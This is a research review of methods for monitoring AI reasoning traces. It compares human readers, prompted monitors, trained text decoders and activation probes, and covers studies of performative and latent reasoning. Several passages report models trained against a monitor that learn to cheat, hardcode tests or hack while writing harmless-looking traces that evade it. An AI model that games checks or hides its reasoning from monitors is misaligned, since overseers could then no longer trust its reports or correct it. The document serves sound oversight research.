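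Training a model against a monitor doesn't always lead to undetected cheating. Anwar and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the monitor on BigMath and gave it more specific instructions. In two of three runs, the trained model cheated little and the monitor was usually right. In the third, the trained model cheated almost every time and the monitor's accuracy fell sharply.

Larger models can do more steps internally, which makes omission easier, but they may also be better at finding and using codes. In a version of the knapsack experiment that rewarded only the correct final answer, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B never did better than chance. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has about eleven times as many parameters, got every answer right by step 30. It had adopted the code described in its prompt, although the reward did not require it to.

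## People, prompted models and trained classifiers reading the same traces

In the reinforcement learning experiments, the readers were a prompted monitor and the trained model itself. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave the same reasoning traces to people, prompted language models and a trained text classifier, and asked each to predict what the model would do next. They also trained an activation probe for the same task.

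The traces came from small open reasoning models responding to harmful requests, such as one about smuggling drugs across a border. Each reader of the text saw the request and the trace, and predicted whether the model's answer would be safe or unsafe. A safe answer is a refusal, or one that gives a malicious user nothing useful. The traces often contain evidence for both outcomes. In one, the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it should not respond, but then responded with instructions.

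The requests came from StrongReject, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, three collections for testing whether models refuse. Each has an automated evaluator, and its classification of the answer served as the true label. To get more examples, Chan and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence and had the model answer from each shortened version. A trace of 500 tokens has about 33 sentences, so the 313 requests in StrongReject produced 10,263 examples for the main model, s1.1-7B.

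There were four kinds of reader:

- Seven computer science graduate students who worked with language models read a small sample of traces.
- GPT-4.1, its smaller version GPT-4.1-nano and the reasoning model o4-mini served as prompted monitors.
- ModernBERT, a language model suited to classifying text, served as the trained decoder. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned it on labelled traces.
- The activation probe was a simple linear one. It condensed the activations at the end of a sentence to 50 numbers, weighted them and added them up.

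Chan and colleagues also tried to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on the labelled traces, but OpenAI's moderation policy did not allow it. ModernBERT was therefore the only text reader they trained for this task, and it is far less capable than the prompted models.

### Scores on the three benchmarks

The main measure was the F1 score for safe answers, which combines precision and recall. The scores below, out of 100, are for s1.1-7B on requests the trained readers had not seen.

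| Reader | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses at the right rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Activation probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The trained text decoder did worse than the prompted model on two benchmarks and better on one. It also did worse on StrongReject with the 14B and 32B versions of s1.1 and with a distilled Qwen model. It appears to have done better with a distilled Llama model, but Chan and colleagues report identical ModernBERT figures for that model and s1.1-7B, so one set is probably a copying error.

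ModernBERT did about as well on StrongReject as a reader that called every answer safe, and worse than one on SORRY-Bench. About 27% of the StrongReject answers were safe, so such a reader would have a recall of 100% and a precision of about 27%, which gives an F1 score of about 43. It would score about 39 on SORRY-Bench and about 50 on HarmBench.

ModernBERT still did better than chance at ranking safe answers above unsafe ones, which Chan and colleagues measured without fixing a cut-off between the two. It scored 48 on StrongReject and 42 on SORRY-Bench, where random guesses score 27 and 24. A better cut-off might have raised its F1 score. GPT-4.1-nano returned only verdicts, so it has no ranking score for comparison.

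ModernBERT's weak results are poor evidence of how little information the traces contain. GPT-4.1-nano extracted more from the StrongReject and SORRY-Bench traces without any training on labels, so ModernBERT missed information that was available in plain words. Its training set was also effectively small, because the thousands of examples came from a few hundred requests and many differed by only a sentence. On HarmBench, where training on labels did help, ModernBERT may have detected signs in the traces that GPT-4.1-nano missed, or it may have learned which kinds of request the model that produced the traces tends to refuse.

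### People with and without labelled examples

For the human study, Chan and colleagues cut the data to 100 training examples and 60 test examples because reading traces is slow. One group of students could study the 100 labelled traces first, and the other received only instructions and an overview of how models refuse.

| | F1 score | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labelled examples | 0.52 | 76% | 0.29 |
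| Without labelled examples | 0.57 | 78% | 0.50 |

The last column is Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The probe, trained on the same 100 examples, had the highest F1 score of all the readers on these 60 traces. GPT-4.1 scored lower even with the 100 examples in its prompt.

The people who had the labelled examples did slightly worse, but this is weak evidence that labels make people worse at the task. The two groups had only seven people in total, and the F1 scores in the group without examples had a spread of 0.11, twice the difference between the groups. If the sample had the same share of safe answers as the full StrongReject data, about 16 of its answers were safe. A person who called every answer unsafe would then have been right 73% of the time, so accuracies of 76% and 78% are only slightly better than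 that.

In interviews afterwards, some people said they had relied on the length of the trace, on transition words or on words such as "illegal", none of which reliably predicted the model's answer. One spent more than an hour on the examples and found no strategy that worked. Another found them intuitive and did not go back to them. One person estimated that studying all 100 examples properly would take at least 12 hours. The group with labels therefore had little training in practice, and its lower agreement is consistent with people picking up different accidental patterns. The study leaves open whether people could learn to read these traces with more practice and feedback.

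### Whether the text lacked the information

Chan and colleagues conclude that the traces are often unfaithful, meaning they don't reflect what the model goes on to do, and that the activations are a more reliable signal. To check whether the traces might instead be illegible, they inspected thousands of them and found coherent English throughout. None of the students reported trouble reading them either. This makes a cipher or a switch of language very unlikely. It does not rule out a subtler code, though nothing in these models' training would have rewarded one.

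The activations contain no information, in Shannon's sense, that the text lacks. A model computes its activations from the text it has received and written so far, so anyone with the request, the trace and a copy of the model can compute them again. The probe does better because the activations contain more usable information. The model's processing has turned something that is hard to extract from the request and the trace into something that a weighted sum of 50 numbers can detect.

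The probe's advantage over text readers may come from the model's reaction to the request. Two models can react differently to the same question about explosives, and a reader unfamiliar with either can't tell how. The activations reflect this particular model's reaction. Chan and colleagues found that the probe's F1 score was already about 50 before the model had written any of its trace, and that it rose steadily to between 75 and 80 by the end. On a slightly different test, the text readers scored about 50 with the whole trace available. Probes trained on finished traces also predicted the outcome from early sentences better than probes trained specifically to forecast it, which suggests that whether the model will comply is often determined early.

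The rise from 50 to nearly 80 suggests that the trace matters too, either because of its content or because writing it gives the model more time to compute. An own-model reader could separate the effect of the request from that of the trace by showing whether the refusal rate differs between traces written for the same request. Chan and colleagues drew one answer from each shortened trace, too few for this test.

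The probe's advantage is also less uniform on ranking than on F1. A classifier built to detect harmful text matched the probe's ranking score on traces from the distilled Qwen model (53 each) and beat it on traces from the distilled Llama model (61 against 54), although the classifier read only text and had no training on this task. Later studies, including *Reasoning Theater* (2026), have also compared probes with text monitors.

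The prompted monitors date from 2025, and a stronger model might detect more in the same traces, though how much more is uncertain. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compares GPT-4.1-mini with a much newer monitor, GPT-5.6-luna, on models that had learned to exploit a flawed reward. On two scores that run from 0 to 1, the newer monitor gained only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. In a task where the models learned to exploit a judge's bias, it caught no more cheating than the older one, and the traces rarely mentioned the bias. Such small gains from a much stronger monitor make it more likely that the information is missing from the traces.

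### People judging which steps mattered

A larger study, *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), asked 80 people with university degrees about the structure of the reasoning in traces where DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solved school maths problems. Each question marked a target sentence in the trace and four earlier ones. Participants had to choose which of the four, if removed, would make the model write a different target sentence.

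To find the right answers, the researchers deleted each earlier sentence in turn and had the model write the target sentence again without random sampling. A language model then judged whether the meaning had changed. Participants also saw how the changed sentence would begin, as a hint.

The 80 participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. A background in science, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no measurable difference. When at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, it was correct only 40% of the time. Participants scored 38% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 21%, below chance, on traces from Qwen3-32B.

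These traces would presumably score high for legibility. Following a text is evidently a different skill from knowing how the model uses it. But the test may be harder than monitoring requires. In one question, about a man who runs sprints, the right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without that sentence, the model continued with "So first, maybe I should find" instead of stating the length of a sprint. This changed the order of presentation, but the model may well have reached the same result. A monitor has to predict whether an agent will cheat, and someone could do that reliably without knowing which filler phrase led to which sentence.

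### Predicting a model from its explanations

Research on explanations has a longer history of testing whether readers can predict a model's outputs. A model is *simulatable* to the extent that they can. In the usual experiment, a reader predicts the model's answer to a new question, first without seeing the model's explanation of an earlier answer and then with it. The improvement measures what the explanation adds, much as usable information measures what a trace adds to a prompt-only baseline.

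In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers had to predict how GPT-4 would answer a variant of a yes-or-no question it had already answered. For example, the original question might be "Do all birds fly?" and the variant "Do some birds fly?". GPT-4's explanations were either step-by-step reasoning or justifications it wrote after answering.

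With the explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Their comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question, but that a persuasive detail could lead someone to abandon a correct first guess. For example, one explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. A person who monitors traces could likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate.

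Language models that took the same test gained far more, about 15 percentage points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one. These figures are not directly comparable with the human ones because the models first had to decide whether the material allowed a prediction. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the weak model scored only 40.5% without explanations, which is worse than chance, probably because it declined to answer many of them. Part of its gain may therefore come from being more willing to guess.

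Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the method to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with other language models as observers. The models had to classify cases, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and the observers predicted how a model would classify a similar patient. Since an observer who is already right 90% of the time can't improve by much, the researchers divided the improvement by the largest one possible:

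$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here A is the observer's accuracy with or without the explanation. If A rises from 80% to 85%, the explanation has corrected a quarter of the errors, so the normalised gain is 25%. The normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. The conclusion was the same with reasoning traces in place of the explanations written for users.

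Another control, which is useful for trained decoders, replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer to the same question. The normalised gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. About nine tenths of the benefit therefore came from what any capable model might have written about the case. The remaining tenth is evidence that models have information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

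Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every observer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would kill four men or four women. It let the car go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The models had no particular reason to mislead anyone in these tests, and Mayne and colleagues leave open how the results would apply to models that have one.

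The test can also serve as a training signal. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains models to write traces that help a simulator predict the models' answers to altered questions, so a model isn't rewarded for using a private code that the simulator can't read. The information bonus that Anwar and colleagues tried rewards a trace even if only the model that wrote it can use it.

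### What a decoder may learn from the prompt

A decoder can predict behaviour just by recognising the task, so its accuracy should be compared with a prompt-only baseline. *Why2Speak* (2026) provides one for a model that decides whether to intervene, using a simple classifier that weighs the words in the input. Before the model had reasoned, activation probes predicted its decision only slightly better than this classifier did, but after the reasoning they did much better. Without the baseline, the early probes' accuracy could have been mistaken for evidence that the model had already decided. Chan and colleagues report no such baseline for their text readers, so it is unclear how much of ModernBERT's 65.0 on HarmBench depends on the traces.

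Subtracting a baseline still allows errors, since a decoder might combine the topic with other clues in ways that the prompt-only decoder can't. Matching the prompts is a stricter control. In the coding example, the developer keeps only tasks on which the agent sometimes weakens the test and sometimes repairs the code, and includes equal numbers of both outcomes for each task, so that the topic carries no information about the outcome.

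Researchers often test a monitor by adding something to a prompt, such as a hint at the answer, and checking whether the monitor notices its influence in the trace. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Be Monitored* that if the model would have given the hinted answer anyway, a monitor that attributes the answer to the hint gets credit for a wrong explanation. They therefore run each task with and without the addition, and show that the usual score can overestimate how often monitors detect behaviour that the addition caused.

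### Length, position and style

The students in Chan and colleagues' study tried to use the length of the trace, and a classifier could do so more successfully. An agent that gives up on a bug may write less before it weakens the test, or more because it tried other things first. In either case length predicts cheating, but a monitor that depends on it would fail as soon as the developer changed the limit on reasoning.

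To measure this, a developer can train a decoder on superficial features alone. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) lists suitable features for individual reasoning steps, including a step's position and length, how many numbers it contains, its similarity to the prompt and to earlier steps, and whether it contains fillers such as "hmm" or "let me think". If a decoder trained only on these features matches one that reads the full text, there is no reason to think the full-text decoder understands a plan.

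Another way to control for such a clue is to shuffle labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state from a trace into another run will succeed. States from early in a trace succeed more often, so a probe might only be detecting position. The researchers shuffled the true labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. These probes could learn only how success varies with position. The original probes scored higher by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

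The same method would suit a text decoder. A developer could shuffle the labels among traces of the same task and similar length, then retrain the decoder. Any accuracy that remains comes from the task and the length.

### Answers copied into the trace

Many traces end with a draft of the answer. A decoder can predict the output from that draft even if the rest of the trace has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this label leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They estimated that about 85% of the explanations people wrote for one set of questions, and 97% for another, revealed the answer by themselves.

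Their correction uses an observer trained to predict a model's output from the input, from the explanation or from both. For each example, they first check whether the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone. If so, they put the example in the leaking group (k = 1), and otherwise in the non-leaking group (k = 0). Within each group they calculate how much the explanation improves on the input:

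$$\text{LAS}_k=A_k(\text{input and explanation})-A_k(\text{input only})$$

Here A is the observer's accuracy in that group. The leakage-adjusted score is the plain average of the two results, so the larger group does not dominate:

$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1)$$

Suppose 800 of 1,000 traces reveal the agent's edit and 200 don't. Adding the trace raises the decoder's accuracy from 70% to 98% in the first group but lowers it from 70% to 66% in the second. The overall improvement is 21.6 points, but the adjusted score is only 12, and the breakdown shows that traces slightly reduce accuracy when they don't contain the answer.

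Hase and colleagues found a real case of this kind. The observer predicted one type of model's outputs from its explanations with 94% accuracy, yet the adjusted score was −16 because the explanations that did not leak tended to mislead the observer. Human ratings would not have revealed the problem, since crowdworkers' ratings of explanation quality followed leakage more closely than they followed the adjusted score.

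The researchers also played the observer for 600 examples. They agreed fairly well with the trained observer about which explanations leaked (a correlation of 0.53) but less well about which ones helped (0.29). The trained observer was better than the researchers at predicting models but worse at predicting people. So a trained decoder is an imperfect stand-in for a human reader, even on short explanations in plain English.

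With a long trace, a developer can also delete the draft answer and see what remains. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) tests this by giving edited reasoning to a language model that has to answer the question. The researchers removed every sentence that announced the answer, which took out between 3% and 11% of the words, and cut progressively more from the end. They also replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one. Accuracy dropped, but the model chose that wrong option only 6–8% of the time. The researchers conclude that the useful material was spread through the text. A trained decoder would need retraining on the shortened traces, since it might otherwise fail only because they look unfamiliar.

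Whether leakage is a fault depends on the purpose. A copied answer doesn't explain why a model acted, but it can help a monitor decide whether to raise an alarm. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* gives an example in which the monitor correctly flagged cheating because the trace included a draft of the final output, which the monitor could check directly.

### Decoders that solve the task themselves

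A reader may also predict a model's answer by solving the problem. If the question is 17 × 24 and the model is usually right, "408" is a good prediction whatever the trace contains. The trace may also help the reader solve the problem, so a prompt-only baseline doesn't fully remove the effect. Hong and Roth told their volunteers to predict the model's answer, not give their own, but a trained decoder gets no such instruction. A developer can check for this by scoring the decoder separately on cases where the model was wrong. A decoder that has only learned the task will keep predicting the correct answer there.

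*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied the same difficulty in activation probes. Researchers had trained probes to identify parts of speech from a language model's activations, and had taken high accuracy as a sign that the model represented grammar. But a powerful probe might score well by recognising each word and learning its part of speech itself, for example that "dog" is a noun.

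Hewitt and Liang therefore gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No language model represents these labels, so a probe can only memorise them. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on this control task its selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored almost the same on the real task (97.2%) but only 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26. The more powerful probe's result is therefore much weaker evidence about the language model.

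For a text decoder, the equivalent is to give all traces of a task the same random label and split each task's traces between the training and test sets. A decoder that predicts these labels on the test traces can recognise tasks and remember their outcomes, so a developer should distrust its accuracy on real labels wherever the two sets share tasks.

Control tasks assume that random labels isolate what the probe itself has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. One method in the paper scored 74% on random labels for words, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although other evidence suggested the opposite. A pretrained language model's representations contain so much information about individual words that they can make even random labels easy to learn. A large language model fine-tuned as a decoder would have the same advantage, so a high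 control score would cast doubt on the decoder's real result without proving it spurious.

### New tasks

Chan and colleagues kept the test requests out of the training set, so a decoder could not memorise them. But both sets came from the same benchmark, with the same harm categories and evaluator. A harder test would train a decoder on one kind of task and evaluate it on another, such as training on bugs in date functions and testing on web servers.

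The kind of misbehaviour can also change. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests whether training on known, easily triggered misbehaviour helps a monitor recognise kinds that it has not seen or that are less explicit. It fine-tunes a small Qwen model on either a full set of 153,581 examples or single categories of misbehaviour from that set.

If a decoder still works on new tasks, it can't have relied on the topics or outcomes of the old ones, though it may still be using length or style. Failure is harder to interpret, because the decoder may have learned either a shortcut or a real signal that takes a different form in other tasks. For example, a model that opens with "To begin" before weakening a test could use another phrase before faking a server log. The developer would then have to collect labels for the new task and retrain the decoder with the same controls.

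## Decoders that read activations instead of text

Chan and colleagues' activation probe usually predicted a model's answers better than readers of the model's traces did. A result like this shows that the model holds the information in a form that a small predictor can use, but not that the text contains it. Suppose the date-parsing agent decides to weaken the test as soon as it reads the task, then writes a bland trace about month lengths. A probe could still predict that decision with 95% accuracy, because the activations that produce each word of the trace also reflect it. A developer who thought the probe used only the text would conclude that the trace contained a hidden code and waste time looking for it.

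The activations at any point in a reasoning trace can reflect the prompt, a file the agent opened, or a habit of choosing easy fixes, as well as the trace itself. Fang and Marks knew that the ROT-13 reasoning they recovered from activations was also in the text, but a developer usually can't be sure that what a decoder recovers appears there.

### Separating the text from the model that wrote it

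To find out whether the text itself contains the information, a developer can compare three readers, using the same labels and the same test cases for each:

- A text decoder gets only the words of the trace.
- A fresh model, which did not write the trace, reads it without the original prompt. A probe on the fresh model's activations can use only what that model works out from the text.
- A probe on the original model reads the activations that the model had while it wrote the trace.

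| Text decoder | Probe on a fresh model | Probe on the original model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The text contains the information. |
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | The text contains it, but the text decoder is too weak to extract it. |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | The model holds the information, and there is no evidence that the text does. |
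| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model may not hold the information yet, or all the readers may be too weak. |

The fresh model must not have the original prompt, because a copy of the original model with the same prompt and trace would recompute the same activations and the comparison would show nothing. Even without the prompt, the fresh model may infer the task from the trace, since traces often restate it, so a prompt-only baseline is still necessary.

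The choice of fresh model also matters. A simple signal such as "To begin" would affect any language model's activations, and the probe would learn its meaning from the labels. But if the code is complex, perhaps only a copy of the model that wrote the trace has learned how to decode it. If a probe works on such a copy but not on an equally capable model from another family, a private code becomes a plausible explanation.

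### Answers that a probe finds before the trace states them

In *Reasoning Theater*, researchers at Goodfire AI and Harvard University measured how early in a reasoning trace one can predict a model's final answer. They tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions. The researchers cut each trace at many points and had three readers predict the final answer from the part before the cut.

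One reader was an attention probe, which takes the activations at every token up to the cut, learns how much weight to give each token, and turns the weighted sum into a probability for each option. Another was forced answering, in which the model itself has to stop reasoning and choose an option immediately. The last was a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted with the question and the partial trace.

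On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers became accurate long before the monitor did. For a question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The researchers call this performative reasoning, because the model goes on writing as if it were undecided. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates.

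To put a number on this, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each reader's accuracy over the course of the trace and compared the slopes:

$$\text{performativity}=\left|\Delta_{\text{probe}}-\Delta_{\text{monitor}}\right|$$

Here Δ is the average slope over steps of 5% of the trace. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% and the monitor's from 20% to 95%. If position in the trace runs from 0 to 1, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.75, and the difference is 0.60. A difference near 0 means that each part of the trace improves the probe's and the monitor's accuracy by about the same amount.

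| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answers and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the difference almost disappears on the harder questions, but for GPT-OSS it falls by only about half. The measure also excludes any constant lead, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score 0.

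Part of the gap comes from the monitor's prompt, which told it not to solve the problem, to treat a discussion of the options as neutral, and to reply "N/A" unless the text clearly leaned towards one option. In effect, the monitor reported whether the trace had committed to an answer, while the probe always had to choose one. A monitor that abstains on an early section gets little or no credit for it, but a probe that guesses from weak evidence will often be right. A fairer comparison would require the monitor to name the most likely option every time.

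Telling Gemini not to solve the problem widens the gap further. MMLU questions are easy for a strong model, so Gemini could probably have predicted many of DeepSeek-R1's answers by answering the questions itself. The researchers had good reason to forbid this, since they wanted to know what the trace revealed. But the probe could use anything in the activations, including DeepSeek-R1's recall of the correct answer.

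The probes predicted answers better than chance while the models were still reading the questions, before there was any trace that could contain a message. On MMLU-Redux, the forced answers were also accurate from the start of the reasoning. The early gap therefore reflects what the model knew before it started to write, and is not evidence of a code. Consistent with this, larger models needed less reasoning before their answers became predictable. Averaged over the whole trace, probe accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose from 55% for the smallest distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to 73% for the largest and 88% for the full model.

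Some of the later text was genuine reasoning. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that level. In these traces, 2.0% of steps contained a correction, a sudden realisation or a reconsideration, compared with 4.5% in the others. For a question about Python, the probe's prediction changed at around the point where the trace mentioned a difference between versions 2 and 3 of the language. But such remarks did not consistently come before or after changes in the probe's confidence, so a "wait" in the text does not reliably mark when the model changes its answer.

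To check that their probe was not solving the questions itself, they also trained one on random labels. That probe scored 28%, close to chance, against 88% for the real one. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because even a powerful probe would score near chance. It can't use random labels for questions to predict the labels of new ones, whereas the labels for words in Hewitt and Liang's control task are fixed. A simpler probe that read only one token's activations scored 32% on the real labels, which suggests that the model doesn't keep its answer readily available at every token.

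### Counting mismatches step by step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the same pattern at each reasoning step, across nine open models and seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens, which converts activations into probabilities for the next word, instead of training a probe. At the end of each step, they counted the model as committed if the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 30%, and the trace as having reached the answer if the correct answer had appeared anywhere in it so far. The two signals agree when both are positive or both are negative.

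They agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement on GPQA-Diamond was between 70% and 81% for all nine models, which fits the finding in *Reasoning Theater* that text and internal readings differ less on those questions. On ProsQA, a planning benchmark, agreement was between 4% and 37%.

Li and colleagues then sorted 168,302 mismatch events into overlapping categories. In the most common category, which covered 58.0% of events, the lens reading hardly changed. They interpret these steps as text that the model writes after it has settled on an answer. The committed answer never changed during such a step in the 314 examples they checked, but this adds little evidence, since they defined the category by its stable reading. In a more informative test, they replaced the text of these steps with other text. Accuracy on the final answer changed by only 0.2 percentage points, so the answers seem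 not to have depended on the original text.

It is less certain whether the models had already committed to an answer. The logit lens estimates the next word, which is usually not the answer after a reasoning step, so a low reading may just mean that the model is about to write something else. A model can also mention the correct answer in its trace while listing the options, well before it endorses one. If the reading then stayed low, the step would count as a mismatch with a stable reading even though the model had not committed to any answer.

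The MMLU-Pro results are another reason for caution. Agreement was 90% for Qwen2.5-7B, 19% for the 14B version and 90% for the 32B version. There is no obvious reason for the 14B model to reason so much less openly than the other two, so the measure may reflect something else, such as how a model formats its answers.

Li and colleagues checked their logit lens readings against other methods. The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer, agreed with the logit lens at least 99.2% of the time, but the two methods are so similar that they could share the same faults. Patchscopes, which transfers an activation into a separate prompt to find out what it represents, agreed on about three quarters of steps. In nearly all the other cases, it detected a commitment that the logit lens had missed. The logit lens therefore tends to miss commitments rather than report false ones, but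 missed commitments can themselves create mismatches.

They also tested whether the activations matter to the answer by altering them. If h is a layer's activation and d the direction that corresponds to the answer word, with length 1, the altered activation is

$$\tilde{h}=h-\alpha\,(h\cdot d)\,d$$

With α = 1, this removes the part of the activation that points towards the answer. Li and colleagues also tried strengths of 3, 5 and 10, and reported whichever changed the answer's probability most. A strength of 10 reverses that part and makes it nine times as large. A change in the output at that strength would show that a strong push away from the answer can affect the model, but not necessarily that the model was relying on the answer at that step.

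Li and colleagues' results also differ from those in *Reasoning Theater* on when traces are most informative. *Reasoning Theater* found that text and probe moved together on questions that required reasoning, while Li and colleagues found that agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy most. Useful reasoning may often be out of step with the model's decision, or the lens may work badly on tasks where the answer emerges gradually.

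### Probes on models that learned to satisfy a monitor

The models in these two studies had not been trained to conceal anything. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* applied probes to open models rewarded both for succeeding at a task and for writing traces that a monitor accepted. One of its two tasks was MBPP, the set of short programming exercises that Anwar and colleagues also used, which allows honest solutions. In the other, Largest Island, the model could earn the reward only by hacking. The models learned to hack while writing harmless-looking traces, as in OpenAI's 2025 experiment.

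Simple linear probes on the activations behind the reasoning text still had high recall after the models had learned to fool the monitor. The activations behind the reasoning and those behind the answer also became less similar when the models hacked. One would expect this if a model writes a conventional trace and produces the hack separately, though a change in representations does not establish that this is what happened.

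The result shows that the models could satisfy the text monitor without removing the relevant information from their activations, which is encouraging for developers who want to catch hacks. But recall is only informative alongside the false alarm rate, because a probe that flags every attempt has a recall of 100%. This matters most in Largest Island, where a model can earn reward only by hacking. Once it has learned how, it will produce few honest attempts, so there may be little data for measuring false alarms.

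The result also does not show whether the plan was still in the text. The probe could have detected a disguised form of the plan there, or it could have picked up the model's learned response to the prompt. Anwar and colleagues' results on MBPP suggest the second explanation is more likely for small models, because hardcoding two test results takes no written reasoning. To check, one could give the same traces, without the prompt, to the model as it was before reinforcement learning and train a probe on its activations. If that probe failed while the original succeeded, the plan would probably be missing from the text.

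### Models that reason without words

Some models use latent reasoning, passing a short series of vectors from one step to the next instead of writing their reasoning in words. This takes less compute but leaves a prompted monitor nothing to read. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared written and latent reasoning in versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model.

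Ferreira and colleagues wanted to detect when a model relied on a hint. They first fine-tuned the models to follow hints, because some of the original versions rarely did. They then asked each question twice, once without a hint and once with a remark in which the user suggested an answer. A model counted as relying on the hint if its answer changed to match the suggestion. The monitor saw only the response to the hinted question.

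The researchers tested two kinds of latent reasoning. CODI trains the hidden steps as a whole to prepare the model for the answer, while SIM-CoT also ties each hidden step to a written one. They translated the hidden steps into words with the logit lens and trained text decoders on those words. They also trained probes on the activations that produce the answer.

The table gives the probability that each reader ranks a case of reliance above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The new tasks come from different datasets of the same general kind. The scores on the original tasks are calculated by adding back the average change that Ferreira and colleagues report.

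| Reasoning and reader | Maths | New maths | Everyday questions | New everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, prompted monitor | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Written, trained text decoder | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written, activation probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| None, activation probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| CODI, decoder of translated steps | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
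| CODI, activation probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT, decoder of translated steps | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT, activation probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On written reasoning, the trained text decoder did only slightly better than the prompted monitor, Qwen3-14B, so there is little sign that the monitor missed something or that the traces contained a code. On everyday questions, the probe scored 13 points higher than the text decoder, but it also scored 0.94 on a model that wrote no reasoning, so the signal it used need not come from a trace. Ferreira and colleagues found that their probes relied mainly on the word that gave the answer.

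They then limited both the text decoder and the probe to the reasoning, which is closer to a test of the text. The text decoder mostly beat the probe on maths with written reasoning, but with latent reasoning the probe beat the decoder that read translated steps. The probe had some advantage on everyday questions, but scores there were generally lower.

The difference between the tasks seems to come from contradictions. When a model relied on the hint in a maths problem, its answer contradicted the last step of its calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% when it didn't rely on the hint. On everyday questions, the chosen option was missing from the reasoning 26% of the time when the model relied on the hint and 7% when it didn't. On these questions, a model can easily write a plausible case for whatever the user suggested. To test this explanation, Ferreira and colleagues took cases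 where the model relied on the hint and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from a random question, which created a contradiction. The text decoder's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the reader's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was written or latent. That holds for the original tasks, but on new everyday questions the probe for SIM-CoT fell almost to chance, while the one for written reasoning still scored 0.76. Other researchers have found that removing the hidden steps does not make such models less accurate on everyday questions, so the hidden steps may contain little that a monitor could use on those questions.

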